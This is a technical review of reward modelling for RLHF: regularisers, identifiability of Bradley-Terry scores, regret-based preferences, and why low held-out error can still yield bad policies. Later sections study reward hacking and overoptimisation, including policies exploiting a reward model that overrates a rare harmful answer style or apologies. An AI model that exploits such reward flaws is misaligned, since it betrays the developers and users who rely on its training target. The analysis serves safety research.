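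Wang, Gan and colleagues varied ε in the 8-billion-parameter version. On held-out pairs from the training collection, accuracy peaked at 71.9 per cent with ε = 0.01, compared with 70.4 per cent at the standard setting of 0.1. On RewardBench, whose pairs come from elsewhere, accuracy peaked at 85.1 per cent with ε = 0.1 and was lower at 0.01. Smoothing above 0.1 reduced accuracy on both. A developer who tuned ε on the validation set would therefore have chosen too little smoothing for RewardBench. The evidence is only suggestive, because the in-distribution test had just 1,000 pairs, and the 1.5-point difference between the two settings is about one standard error. The 85.1 per cent figure is also slightly inflated, because the RewardBench results helped to select the setting.

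Smoothing accounts for the smaller part of GRAM's advantage. In the 3-billion-parameter version, removing smoothing lowered RewardBench accuracy from 83.6 to 82.1 per cent and in-distribution accuracy from 70.6 to 68.4 per cent. Leaving out the first training stage lowered RewardBench accuracy by 3.9 points.

A margin term works in the opposite direction. It changes the loss to −log σ(m − k), with a larger k for pairs in which one response is much better, so a pair needs a wider margin m before its gradient fades. On a single pair, the margin still grows without limit. The hinge loss, max(0, k − m), stops this growth by dropping to zero once the margin reaches k.

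Results conflict on whether margin terms help. Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who used ten reward models to find suspect labels, concluded that adapting the margin to each pair helps with almost all preference data. In Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, a margin term raised RewardBench accuracy from 64.5 to 66.1 per cent for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs, but lowered it from 68.2 to 62.8 for a 7-billion-parameter one. If the margin k comes from ratings of how much better one response is, it also adds information that the win-or-lose label lacks, so it is no longer purely a regulariser.

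### Keeping the model's ability to write

A language model learns a great deal about text before anyone turns it into a reward model. The new output layer starts with random weights, and Yang and colleagues argue that early training through it can distort what the model already knows. Their method, GRM, keeps the original text-writing layer alongside the new one. Both read the same h, and training minimises

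(1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text loss,

where the text loss is −log σ(β log π(y⁺)) and π(y⁺) is the probability that the text-writing layer gives to the preferred response. By default α is 0.01 and β is 0.1. The text loss acts on h, since h has to remain useful for writing as well as for scoring.

Some evidence for distortion comes from reward models trained on only 8,000 pairs. On HHH-Alignment, a benchmark of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a model with everything frozen except a small classifier on top reached 68.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and 71.9 for GRM. On MT-Bench, a second outside benchmark, freezing and ordinary fine-tuning did equally well.

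With 400,000 training pairs, GRM raised accuracy from 72.1 to 73.2 per cent on held-out pairs from the same collection, and from 73.4 to 79.8 per cent on HHH-Alignment. The benefit was larger with less training data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best version of the text loss that rewards preferred responses added 3.2 points on RewardBench with 400,000 pairs and 10.2 points with 40,000.

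Later comparisons are less consistent. Wang, Gan and colleagues added GRM's text loss to conventional reward models. RewardBench accuracy rose from 74.1 to 77.4 per cent at 8 billion parameters but fell from 72.8 to 71.2 per cent at 3 billion. HHH-Alignment scores also rose at the larger size and fell at the smaller. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because the original experiments found gains at 2 billion parameters. The best α may vary between base models, and in Yang and colleagues' tests, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 removed much of the benefit.

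*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines a retained text loss with a margin term in a reward model for role-playing chatbots. The margin depends on the text loss on the rejected response minus the text loss on the preferred one. Training requires a wider margin when the preferred response has the lower text loss and a narrower margin when the rejected response does. The narrower margin limits the damage from a wrong label. The paper reports a 13 per cent improvement over Bradley-Terry in ranking preferences. But the full method also adds training pairs from a pool of 20,000 unlabelled samples, so the new loss may explain only part of the gain.

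Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, also work with h but add no text loss. For the output layer, the size of the Bradley-Terry gradient on one pair is

(1 − σ(m)) × distance between h⁺ and h⁻.

The first factor measures how wrong the prediction is, and the second measures the distance between the two responses' h. Two programs that differ by one faulty line have nearly the same h, so the pair has little effect on training even when the model ranks it wrongly. A refusal and a harmful answer are far apart, so that pair has a large effect. Xie and colleagues' method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's own distance. This improved accuracy by more than 5 per cent on RewardBench's reasoning category, which has many such close pairs. NormBT changes how much each pair affects training, but it doesn't bound the margin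 on any of them.

### Whether regularisers add information

There is a good argument that regularisation can't fix a poor preference dataset. If 100 annotators compared the two replies to the panicking user and 84 chose the warm one, minimising the loss alone would give a margin of about 1.66, which would reflect how annotators choose. Adding the squared-score penalty with λ = 0.1 gives almost the same margin from a single label, and would do so even if 99 in 100 annotators preferred the warm reply. Penalising the size of the scores also doesn't help identify whether the annotator was rewarding warmth, length or specific advice.

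Reward models can fit the same preference pairs about equally well and still score new responses differently, so it matters which of them training produces. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds and had nearly equal held-out accuracy. Two models with different pretraining seeds still chose different best responses from the same 16 more than half the time. A regulariser that favours the better of such models improves transfer without new labels.

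The clearest evidence for this comes from a variant of GRM in which Yang and colleagues replaced the preferred responses in the text loss with web pages, papers and books, which don't show which responses annotators prefer. With 400,000 preference pairs, the variant raised HHH-Alignment accuracy from 73.4 to 79.2 per cent, nearly as much as the standard version did. With 40,000 pairs, it raised accuracy from 70.3 to 74.5 per cent, about half the standard version's gain. The text loss probably helps by preserving knowledge from pretraining that the preference loss would otherwise overwrite. A penalty on the size of scores provides no comparable source of knowledge.

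### Gains in trained policies

The results so far are accuracies on fixed pairs. They are the only evidence given here for NormBT's reasoning gain and GRAM's choice of ε. Sum-to-zero regularisation, GRM and GRAM also have results from policies.

Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained other reward models, of the same size or smaller, on 20,000 pairs it had labelled. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses, selecting with the 7-billion-parameter GRM raised the true reward by about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. When they trained policies by reinforcement learning, the true reward soon fell with the ordinary models but rose with GRM. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 100 prompts, preferring the GRM-trained policy on 73 and the other on 21, with 6 ties. These runs had no KL penalty, so overoptimisation was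 easier to provoke, and GRM's advantage may be smaller in ordinary training.

Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against their 3-billion-parameter reward models. The true reward stagnated in the second half of training with plain Bradley-Terry but kept rising with the sum-to-zero penalty. They repeated the comparison with 8-billion-parameter reward models, measuring the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rate was 2.59 per cent before reinforcement learning, 8.41 per cent after training on the ordinary model and 9.02 per cent with the penalty. The paper's "7% increase" is the relative difference between the last two figures, which differ by only 0.6 percentage points. Response length changed much more, falling from an average of 2,180 to 1,337.

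The training method used the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so any shared offset cancelled out. Centring the scores therefore can't have helped these policies. The penalty must have helped by changing the ranking of responses or the spacing between their scores, and spacing also affects how fast a policy learns.

Studies disagree on whether label smoothing improves the trained policy. Wang, Gan and colleagues found that smoothing an ordinary generative reward model raised its RewardBench accuracy only from 80.0 to 80.7 per cent, but raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate from 5.80 to 7.94. Full GRAM reached a win rate of 11.12, and a conventional reward model with GRM's text loss reached 4.13. Yang and colleagues found that the true reward fell quickly when they optimised against conventional reward models with label smoothing. An error in their printed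 formula may explain the difference. The formula uses log σ(m) in both terms, but the second should use log σ(−m). With their ε of 0.1, the printed version only multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.8. If their code has the same error, they never tested smoothing. If the error is only in print, smoothing may work better for generative reward models than for conventional ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps with noisy preferences if developers can identify the noisy pairs accurately, whereas the other two teams smoothed every label equally.

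## What a perfect fit to the pairs leaves undetermined

Even with unlimited data, a regulariser has many reward functions to choose between. Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses to every prompt without error, and the reward model reaches 100 per cent pairwise accuracy. This fixes only the order of the responses to each prompt. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores, even a different one for each prompt, leaves that order unchanged.

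Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. The ranking of responses to each prompt is identifiable from accuracy alone, but the distances between their scores are not.

### One ranking, two policies

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 10, and a reward model scores them 0, 9 and 10. The model ranks all three pairs correctly, but it rates the middle response nearly as good as the best one, when that response is nearly as bad as the worst.

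A policy trained with a KL penalty does not simply pick the top response. With enough training it reaches

new probability = starting probability × exp(score / β) / Z,

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built on this formula to train policies directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. If the starting policy chooses uniformly and β is 5, the two sets of rewards lead to these policies:

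| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Probability after training on true rewards | Probability after training on learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| Middle | 1 | 9 | 12.7% | 41.9% |
| Best | 10 | 10 | 76.9% | 51.2% |

The first policy earns an average true reward of 7.82 and the second 5.54. The starting policy earns 3.67, so the wrong spacing loses more than half of the possible gain. Lowering β to about 0.88 would raise the second policy's reward to 7.82, but would leave it further from its starting point (a KL divergence of 0.54 instead of 0.40). A developer who can't see the true rewards also wouldn't know that β needed lowering.

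Best-of-n sampling is unharmed. With four responses from the starting policy, the average true reward is 8.21 with either set of scores.

Spacing also matters with real reward models. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider one response that beats a good reference answer 99 per cent of the time and another that beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but with raw Bradley-Terry scores and β = 1, training makes the second response about ten times more likely relative to the first. They replaced each score with log σ(score − reference score), which compresses the differences among good responses and reduces the factor of 10 to 1.01. They trained policies for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and in both cases the transformed scores gave higher win rates for a given KL divergence.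 The transformation doesn't change how responses to the same prompt are ranked, so the improvement must have come from the spacing.

### What the Bradley-Terry likelihood adds

The Bradley-Terry loss can recover more than the order because annotators are inconsistent. If two responses have true rewards of 0 and 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will choose the better one 73 per cent of the time. If the rewards are 0 and 9, they will choose it 99.99 per cent of the time. With enough repeated comparisons, the share p of annotators who choose the better response gives the margin:

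m = log(p / (1 − p)).

Noisy labels of this kind are therefore more informative than perfect ones, which give only the order, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

A perfect fit to the pairs does not determine the constant added to the rewards for each prompt, which is the offset that reward centring controls. Rafailov and colleagues show that this is harmless for a policy trained with a KL penalty. Adding a constant multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, and dividing by the normaliser Z removes that factor.

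Margins are harder to recover in practice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets usually contain a single comparison of any two responses, so the share p cannot be observed. The margin then depends on what the model has learned from other pairs and on the penalty. Large margins are hard to measure even with repeated labels, because at a margin of 9 annotators would choose the worse response only about once in 8,100 comparisons.

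The share p must also depend on the margin as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Whitfill and Slocum contrast fixing an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose the better version almost every time in both cases, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Their statistical evidence is weaker. They asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better response, collected over 25,000 answers, and found that the amounts did not follow a logistic distribution. But the model assumes logistic noise only in the choice between two particular responses, and makes no assumption about how the true differences are distributed across a dataset.

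Annotators may be more consistent about some responses than others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) allows for this by giving each response both an average reward and a spread, and proves that pairs alone cannot determine these two values. Adding absolute judgements can determine them, provided we know the probability that each response's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds.

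A chain of comparisons must also link two responses to determine the difference between their scores. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, adding a constant to the scores of A and B changes neither margin, so the difference between the scores of A and C could be anything. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that a typical dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response appears in one pair and no chain connects one pair to another.

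Reward models compute every score from shared features, so a comparison of two apologies also affects the scores of other apologies. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that scores are comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. Any other comparison of scores depends on the network's built-in tendency to treat some responses as alike, rather than on evidence from annotators.

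### The loss as a projection

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, do not assume that scores exist. They start from the probability ω that the data show the first response in a pair as preferred, and prove that the expected Bradley-Terry loss equals

constant + Z × average KL divergence between ω and σ(m),

where Z is now another constant that does not depend on the reward model. The KL divergence here measures the gap between the actual choice probability and the predicted one, and the average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. Training therefore looks for the Bradley-Terry model closest to the actual preferences, much as a geometric projection finds the nearest point on a plane. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model can represent them, the fit is exact on the pairs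 that annotators compare.

When majority preferences form a cycle, the fitted scores depend on which pairs appear most often. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. If the pair of A and B is more common than the other two, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. That order contradicts two of the three majority preferences, and collecting more data in the same proportions would not change it.

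In a synthetic test, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of preferences so that no Bradley-Terry model could match them, without changing which Bradley-Terry model was nearest. With 131,072 training pairs, reward models trained on the original and altered preferences both came close to that nearest model. Their predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones.

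They also give a condition under which the Bradley-Terry model is right. Suppose that, for each prompt, one process generates the preferred response and another independently generates the rejected one, with probabilities p₊ and p₋. How often y appears as preferred over y′, divided by how often the reverse happens, is then

p₊(y) p₋(y′) / (p₊(y′) p₋(y)).

This is exactly what a Bradley-Terry model predicts if each response has the score

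r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)).

Independence is sufficient but not necessary, since other ways of collecting pairs can give the same choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the condition fails when someone creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

The formula also shows that the recovered score may not measure quality. If all the preferred responses come from a strong model and all the rejected ones from a weak model, independence holds and the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. But the score then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response, so it can reflect stylistic habits unrelated to quality.

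### Margin and connectivity

With limited data, Pukdee and colleagues find that two quantities govern accuracy. One is the true margin, because a reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the margin is smaller than the margin itself. The other is connectivity, which generalises the idea of chains of comparisons to models that share features. They define it by taking any two candidate reward functions f and g and computing

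(average squared difference between their margins on training pairs) / (variance of f − g on test responses).

The variance is calculated within each prompt, so adding a constant for each prompt does not change it. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio over all choices of f and g. If it is close to zero, two functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons but differ widely on the test responses. The bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

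To measure both quantities on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. Each model was a linear output layer on frozen representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four on the same responses from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, with labels from a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
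|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (mostly safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beats HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF despite smaller margins, which fits the theory, and UltraFeedback does best with large margins and fairly high connectivity. But UltraFeedback also benefits from matching the test data, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. The true margins are unknown, so the reported ones come from the trained reward models and partly reflect how training scaled the scores. Four datasets are too few to separate these influences. In synthetic tests with a known true reward, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

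### Changes that comparisons cannot detect

A reward model usually gives a chat response a single score. In a control task, annotators compare trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and the reward model has to divide the credit among the steps. Skalse and colleagues ask which changes to the reward function leave all such comparisons the same. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that a trajectory's score is its discounted sum of rewards, with each later step's reward multiplied by a further factor of γ.

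Potential shaping is one such change. Choose any function Φ of the state that has the same value in every starting state, and let the reward for moving from state s to state s′ become

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping adds a term at each step that the next step cancels, so the total for a complete trajectory changes only by −Φ of the starting state. This change is the same for every trajectory, so no comparison can reveal it. It is harmless because potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, even if actions start to have different effects. But the shaping depends on the discount factor γ, so a developer who later trains a policy with a different γ loses this guarantee.

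Comparisons also cannot reveal the reward for a transition that never happens. Suppose a software agent is trained on machines where it has no permission to delete a shared folder. No trajectory includes the deletion, so any reward for it fits the data equally well. This matters only when someone runs the agent on a machine where it can delete the folder.

If annotators can compare fragments from anywhere in a task, including fragments of different lengths, potential shaping becomes detectable and only the rewards for impossible transitions remain undetermined. If the choices contain no noise, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, and in some environments the spacing is too.

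Learning from expert demonstrations leaves a more serious ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 5 and 5, so an expert would behave identically under both. If the first outcome becomes 90 per cent likely in a new environment, the averages are 9 and 5, and the best action may change. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when data leave this ambiguity, a reward function that fits them perfectly can give an action any average reward in states where the action's effects have changed. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action. Comparing the two outcomes would resolve the ambiguity, provided annotators judge them by their summed reward.

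### Preferences that reflect regret

People may judge decisions rather than outcomes. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that annotators respond to a trajectory segment's regret, which is how much reward its decisions give up compared with the best possible ones. In one example, every step costs one point until an agent reaches its goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a summed reward of −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4. Most people would presumably prefer the steps towards the goal.

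Knox and colleagues tested whether regret or summed reward better predicts people's preferences, using 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a delivery van moving around a grid. Predictions based on regret had a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The participants had first learned the reward function and practised the task, so the result may not carry over to annotators who are less familiar with what they are judging.

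Regret preferences can also identify the best policy in cases where summed-reward preferences can't. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the prize were 9. Annotators who rank outcomes without error by summed reward put winning first, the safe action second and losing last in both cases, so their labels are identical and can't identify the better action. Annotators who judge by regret would prefer the risky action when the prize is 11, even when it loses, and the safe one when the prize is 9. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) similarly reports that when policies learn from comparisons alone and outcomes are random, training can favour an action with a lower average reward.

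Even with noisy labels, comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step, because the constant cancels out of every margin. But such a constant can change the agent's behavior. If it raises the reward for each step from −1 to +1, the agent has a reason never to reach the goal. This does not contradict the results of Skalse and colleagues, because their setting includes comparisons between fragments of different lengths, which would reveal the constant.

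Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examine what happens when annotators judge by regret but developers fit the labels as summed reward. The learned function then approximates the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for worse ones. Knox et al. prove that using the exact optimal advantage as a reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This may explain why the usual method works even though it describes people's choices poorly. But estimation errors can break the guarantee. If they give a loop of actions a positive total, a policy can get more reward by repeating the loop than by finishing the task.

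The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same. Rewards with the same optimal advantage can favor different behavior once actions have different effects, so even perfect regret preferences do not ensure transfer. The learned thermostat reward from the first section has the same weakness, because it encodes the right decisions for a room that warms quickly but not the comfortable temperature on which those decisions depend.

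Regret and summed reward predict the same preferences between two complete replies to the same prompt when nothing follows the replies. The distinction matters for longer conversations and agents. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training annotators and designing interfaces so that people judge the way the reward model assumes they do.

### Where the order is enough

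Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to recover differences in reward, because developers want the best response and any increasing function of the true reward puts the same response first. On this view the Bradley-Terry model is optional, and as an alternative they train an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response won its comparison and use its output as the score.

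The argument is correct for best-of-n sampling, for rejection sampling that keeps the top response to each prompt, and for a policy that can freely choose the best response to every prompt with no KL penalty. Sun and colleagues limit their claim to settings of this kind, and they judged the reward models from more than 12,000 experimental runs by best-of-n sampling alone. Their definition of correct order also covers responses to different prompts, but ordinary datasets contain no such comparisons. A developer who fine-tunes on the top tenth of responses across all prompts would need that broader order, because adding a different arbitrary constant to the rewards for each prompt would affect which responses were selected.

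The argument fails under a KL penalty, as the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 10 shows, and it also fails when a policy has to trade one prompt off against another. Whitfill and Slocum imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another that makes improvements worth 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, although the first is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm using only the order of responses can always pick the better model. Such trade-offs seem to occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a policy directly on preference pairs, the average loss fell, but the loss rose on 27 of 100 validation examples.

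Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion for policies that cannot tell which prompts need which approach. Suppose a policy has to use one of three strategies on all three prompts, with these true rewards:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
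| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The cautious strategy is the best choice overall but doesn't come first on any prompt. Standard RLHF here in effect counts how many rivals each strategy beats, which gives the direct strategy 4 points, the cautious one 3 and the specialised one 2. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suggest this is one reason preference training discourages models from checking and revising their reasoning. When Gemini 2.0 Pro compared correct solutions to 50 reasoning problems, it usually preferred the one that went straight to the answer over the one that backtracked.

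They also prove that for any training algorithm, there is some true reward for which noiseless comparisons produce a policy that is worse than the best available one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often such rewards arise. Noise that follows the Bradley-Terry formula could supply the missing reward differences, but only if developers know that annotators choose that way.

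The spacing between scores also matters when developers add up scores from several reward models. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference answers 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that does so 45 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 99 per cent on harmlessness. The raw Bradley-Terry scores have the same total, so training would not favour either response. With the transformed scores, the balanced response becomes about 1.8 times more likely relative to the other. Both versions rank the two responses identically on each quality and differ only in the spacing of their scores.

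## Why low held-out error can still produce a bad policy

Reward models misrank some pairs of responses, and held-out error is the fraction they misrank in the validation set. Policy training raises the probability of the responses that score highest, even when those scores are wrong. A mistake that affects almost no validation pairs can therefore determine what the policy writes.

Suppose a harmful answer style makes up one in 10,000 of a language model's responses, and the reward model wrongly gives it the highest score. A preference pair contains two responses, so the style appears in about 2 pairs in 10,000. Even if the reward model ranks all of those pairs backwards, its accuracy falls by only 0.02 percentage points. A validation set of 2,000 pairs has a two-in-three chance of containing no example of the style. But a policy that maximises the score without any penalty will produce only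 responses in that style.

A weaker optimiser may not expose the mistake. Best-of-n returns the harmful style whenever it appears among the n responses, which happens 0.16 per cent of the time with 16 responses, 9.5 per cent with 1,000 and 63 per cent with 10,000. With a KL penalty of strength β, the exp(score / β) weighting from the previous section gives the style half of the probability once its score is 9.2β above the rest, since exp(9.2) is about 10,000. This is a lead of 0.92 when β is 0.1.

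The flaw can be much more common and still leave accuracy high. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes three outputs with starting probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 per cent and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward ranks the third output highest, then the first, then the second. When pairs of different outputs are sampled from the starting model, it ranks 92 per cent of them correctly, which is better than most real reward models do on human preferences. The starting model's average quality is 0.74, but a policy that fully maximises this reward always produces the third output, so its average quality is 0.4.

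### When a data distribution is safe

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask which training data rule out such failures. They fix a permitted error ε and a regret limit L. A data distribution is safe if, for every reward model with an average error of at most ε on that distribution, every policy that is optimal for that model has regret below L. The error is the absolute difference between learned and true reward, divided by the range of the true reward. They rescale regret so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1.

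The first theorem is encouraging. If the data distribution gives every possible response to every prompt a positive probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. As the average error shrinks towards zero, the learned reward approaches the true one everywhere, and eventually both have the same best policies.

The difficulty is how small ε has to be. Lukas Fluri, in a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, gives this sufficient condition:

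ε < (1 − γ) / √2 × (range of policy returns / range of rewards) × (lowest probability in the data) × L.

Here γ is the discount factor, and a policy's return is its expected discounted sum of rewards. For a single reply to a single prompt, γ is 0 and the range of returns equals the range of rewards. With 1,000 equally likely responses and a regret limit of 0.1, the permitted average error is 0.1 / (1,000 × √2), or about 0.00007 of the reward range.

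A direct calculation gives nearly the same figure. With true rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, the policy has a regret of 0.1 or more only if the reward model scores some response at least as high as the best one, even though that response's true reward is at least 0.1 lower. The errors on those two responses must then add up to at least 0.1. Each response has a weight of 1/1,000, so the average error is at least 0.0001. The general condition is stricter by a factor of √2, and the paper proves that it is never too strict by more than that.

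For a given number of responses, the permitted error is largest when all of them are equally likely. If the least likely response has a probability of one in 10,000, the permitted error falls to 0.000007. The condition is practically impossible to meet for language models, because a 100-token reply has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ even if each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability of one half, and most possible replies are far less likely.

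Developers can't make ε arbitrarily small, so Fluri and colleagues also consider a fixed ε. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L, and its outputs have a total probability below ε in the data distribution. A reward model can give those outputs the top score and be exactly right about everything else. Its average error stays below ε, but the bad policy is optimal under it, so the data distribution is unsafe.

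Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to score refusals highly when users ask how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can take many forms, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. That form is so rare in the data that the reward model could score it highly with almost no increase in training error.

Collecting a better mix of data does not always help. Suppose the error ε is 0.01 and there are more than 100 harmful styles with no outputs in common. The styles' shares of the data can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one style has a share below 1 per cent. The previous argument applies to that style, so every data distribution is unsafe, and only a lower error would restore the guarantee.

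For policies trained without a penalty, the paper also shows that a distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. Writing these down requires the true reward and a full description of the environment, so they can be used as a test only in toy problems.

### What a penalty on the policy changes

Fluri and colleagues also prove a positive result for policies trained with a KL or similar penalty. If the data cover everything and the starting policy leaves room for improvement under the penalised true reward, a small enough error guarantees that training reduces regret, but the error must again be very small.

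With a penalty, a reward model has to overrate a bad output by more to produce a bad policy, but if that output is rare, even a large overestimate adds little to the average error. In the harmful-style example, suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, the style's true reward is 0, and β is 0.1. A learned score of 2.4 for the style is enough to give it at least 99 per cent of the trained policy's output, even if every other response scores 1. The average error is only 2.4 / 10,000, or 0.00024. Pairwise accuracy falls by at most 0.02 percentage points, because a misranked pair counts once however wide the margin. The Bradley-Terry loss does depend on the margin, but it rises by less than 0.0004.

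Under the general theorem, which covers any continuous penalty, a distribution is unsafe if it gives the outputs of a worst possible policy a probability of at most ε / (1 + C). C depends on the environment, the regret limit and the penalty.

A separate theorem covers standard RLHF, where the starting model generates the responses, preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and training uses a KL penalty. The data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one response that is both poor and sufficiently unlikely under the starting model. Which responses count as poor depends on the regret limit, L. If true rewards run from 0 to 10 and L is 0.5, any response with a reward below 5 counts as poor. Fluri expects real language models to meet this condition because they concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

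### How far the worst case is from practice

These theorems establish that a bad reward model with low error exists, but they don't estimate how likely training is to find it. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and calls the results weak evidence that current alignment methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use. A network that has learned to penalise bomb instructions in English may well penalise the emoji version too, because it computes both scores from shared features.

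This failure can also occur without an adversary. In the three-option example from Zhu and colleagues, ordinary training gave the highest score to an option that had won its only comparison by luck. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and its policy then exploited this.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives a more optimistic analysis of a policy that always picks the response with the highest learned reward. If the best response usually has a much higher true reward than the others, moderate errors won't change which one the policy picks. For example, if the best response leads by 5, the learned reward can be off by up to 2.5 on every response without ranking a worse one above it.

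To express how clear the preferences are, Luo and colleagues use a number α between 0 and 1. It controls how quickly prompts become rare as the best response's chance of beating a rival approaches one half. Their bound is

regret ≤ constant × (squared error)^(1 / (3 − 2α)).

The same error gives a much stronger guarantee when preferences are clearer, meaning α is larger. With a squared error of 0.001 and a constant of 1, the bound is 0.1 when α is 0, about 0.03 when α is 0.5, and close to 0.001 as α approaches 1.

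This doesn't contradict Fluri and colleagues, because the two papers weight errors differently. Luo and colleagues sum the squared errors on all possible responses with equal weight, so a large error on a rare response counts in full. To show that training makes this sum small, they assume that comparisons link all the responses well enough, which is similar to the connectivity condition in the previous section. If one response appears in only 2 of 10,000 pairs, their bound on the squared error grows by a factor of several thousand.

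Their experiments support the claim about clarity. They trained networks on 16,384 synthetic comparisons, with preferences made close to random for 10 to 80 per cent of them, and regret rose with the share of these ambiguous comparisons. But each prompt had only two possible responses, so there was no rare third response for a policy to find.

### Counting mistakes and weighing them

Best-of-n is easier to analyse than reinforcement learning because it can make any response at most n times as likely as it was under the starting model. When n is 16, the harmful style can rise from 1 in 10,000 responses to at most 16 in 10,000, however high its score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this limit to relate pairwise error to the quality of the selected response. Pairwise error here is how often the learned and true rewards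 rank two responses from the starting model differently, with ties counting as half.

They measure quality by win rate, the chance that the selected response has a higher true reward than a fresh response from the starting model. Compared with any other policy, best-of-n loses at most the sum of two terms, up to a constant factor. One is roughly

n × pairwise error × log(1 / pairwise error),

and it grows as the search finds more of the reward model's mistakes. The other shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include the kind of response that the better policy would write. Sriraman and Block prove that no other way of choosing among sampled responses has a much better worst-case guarantee.

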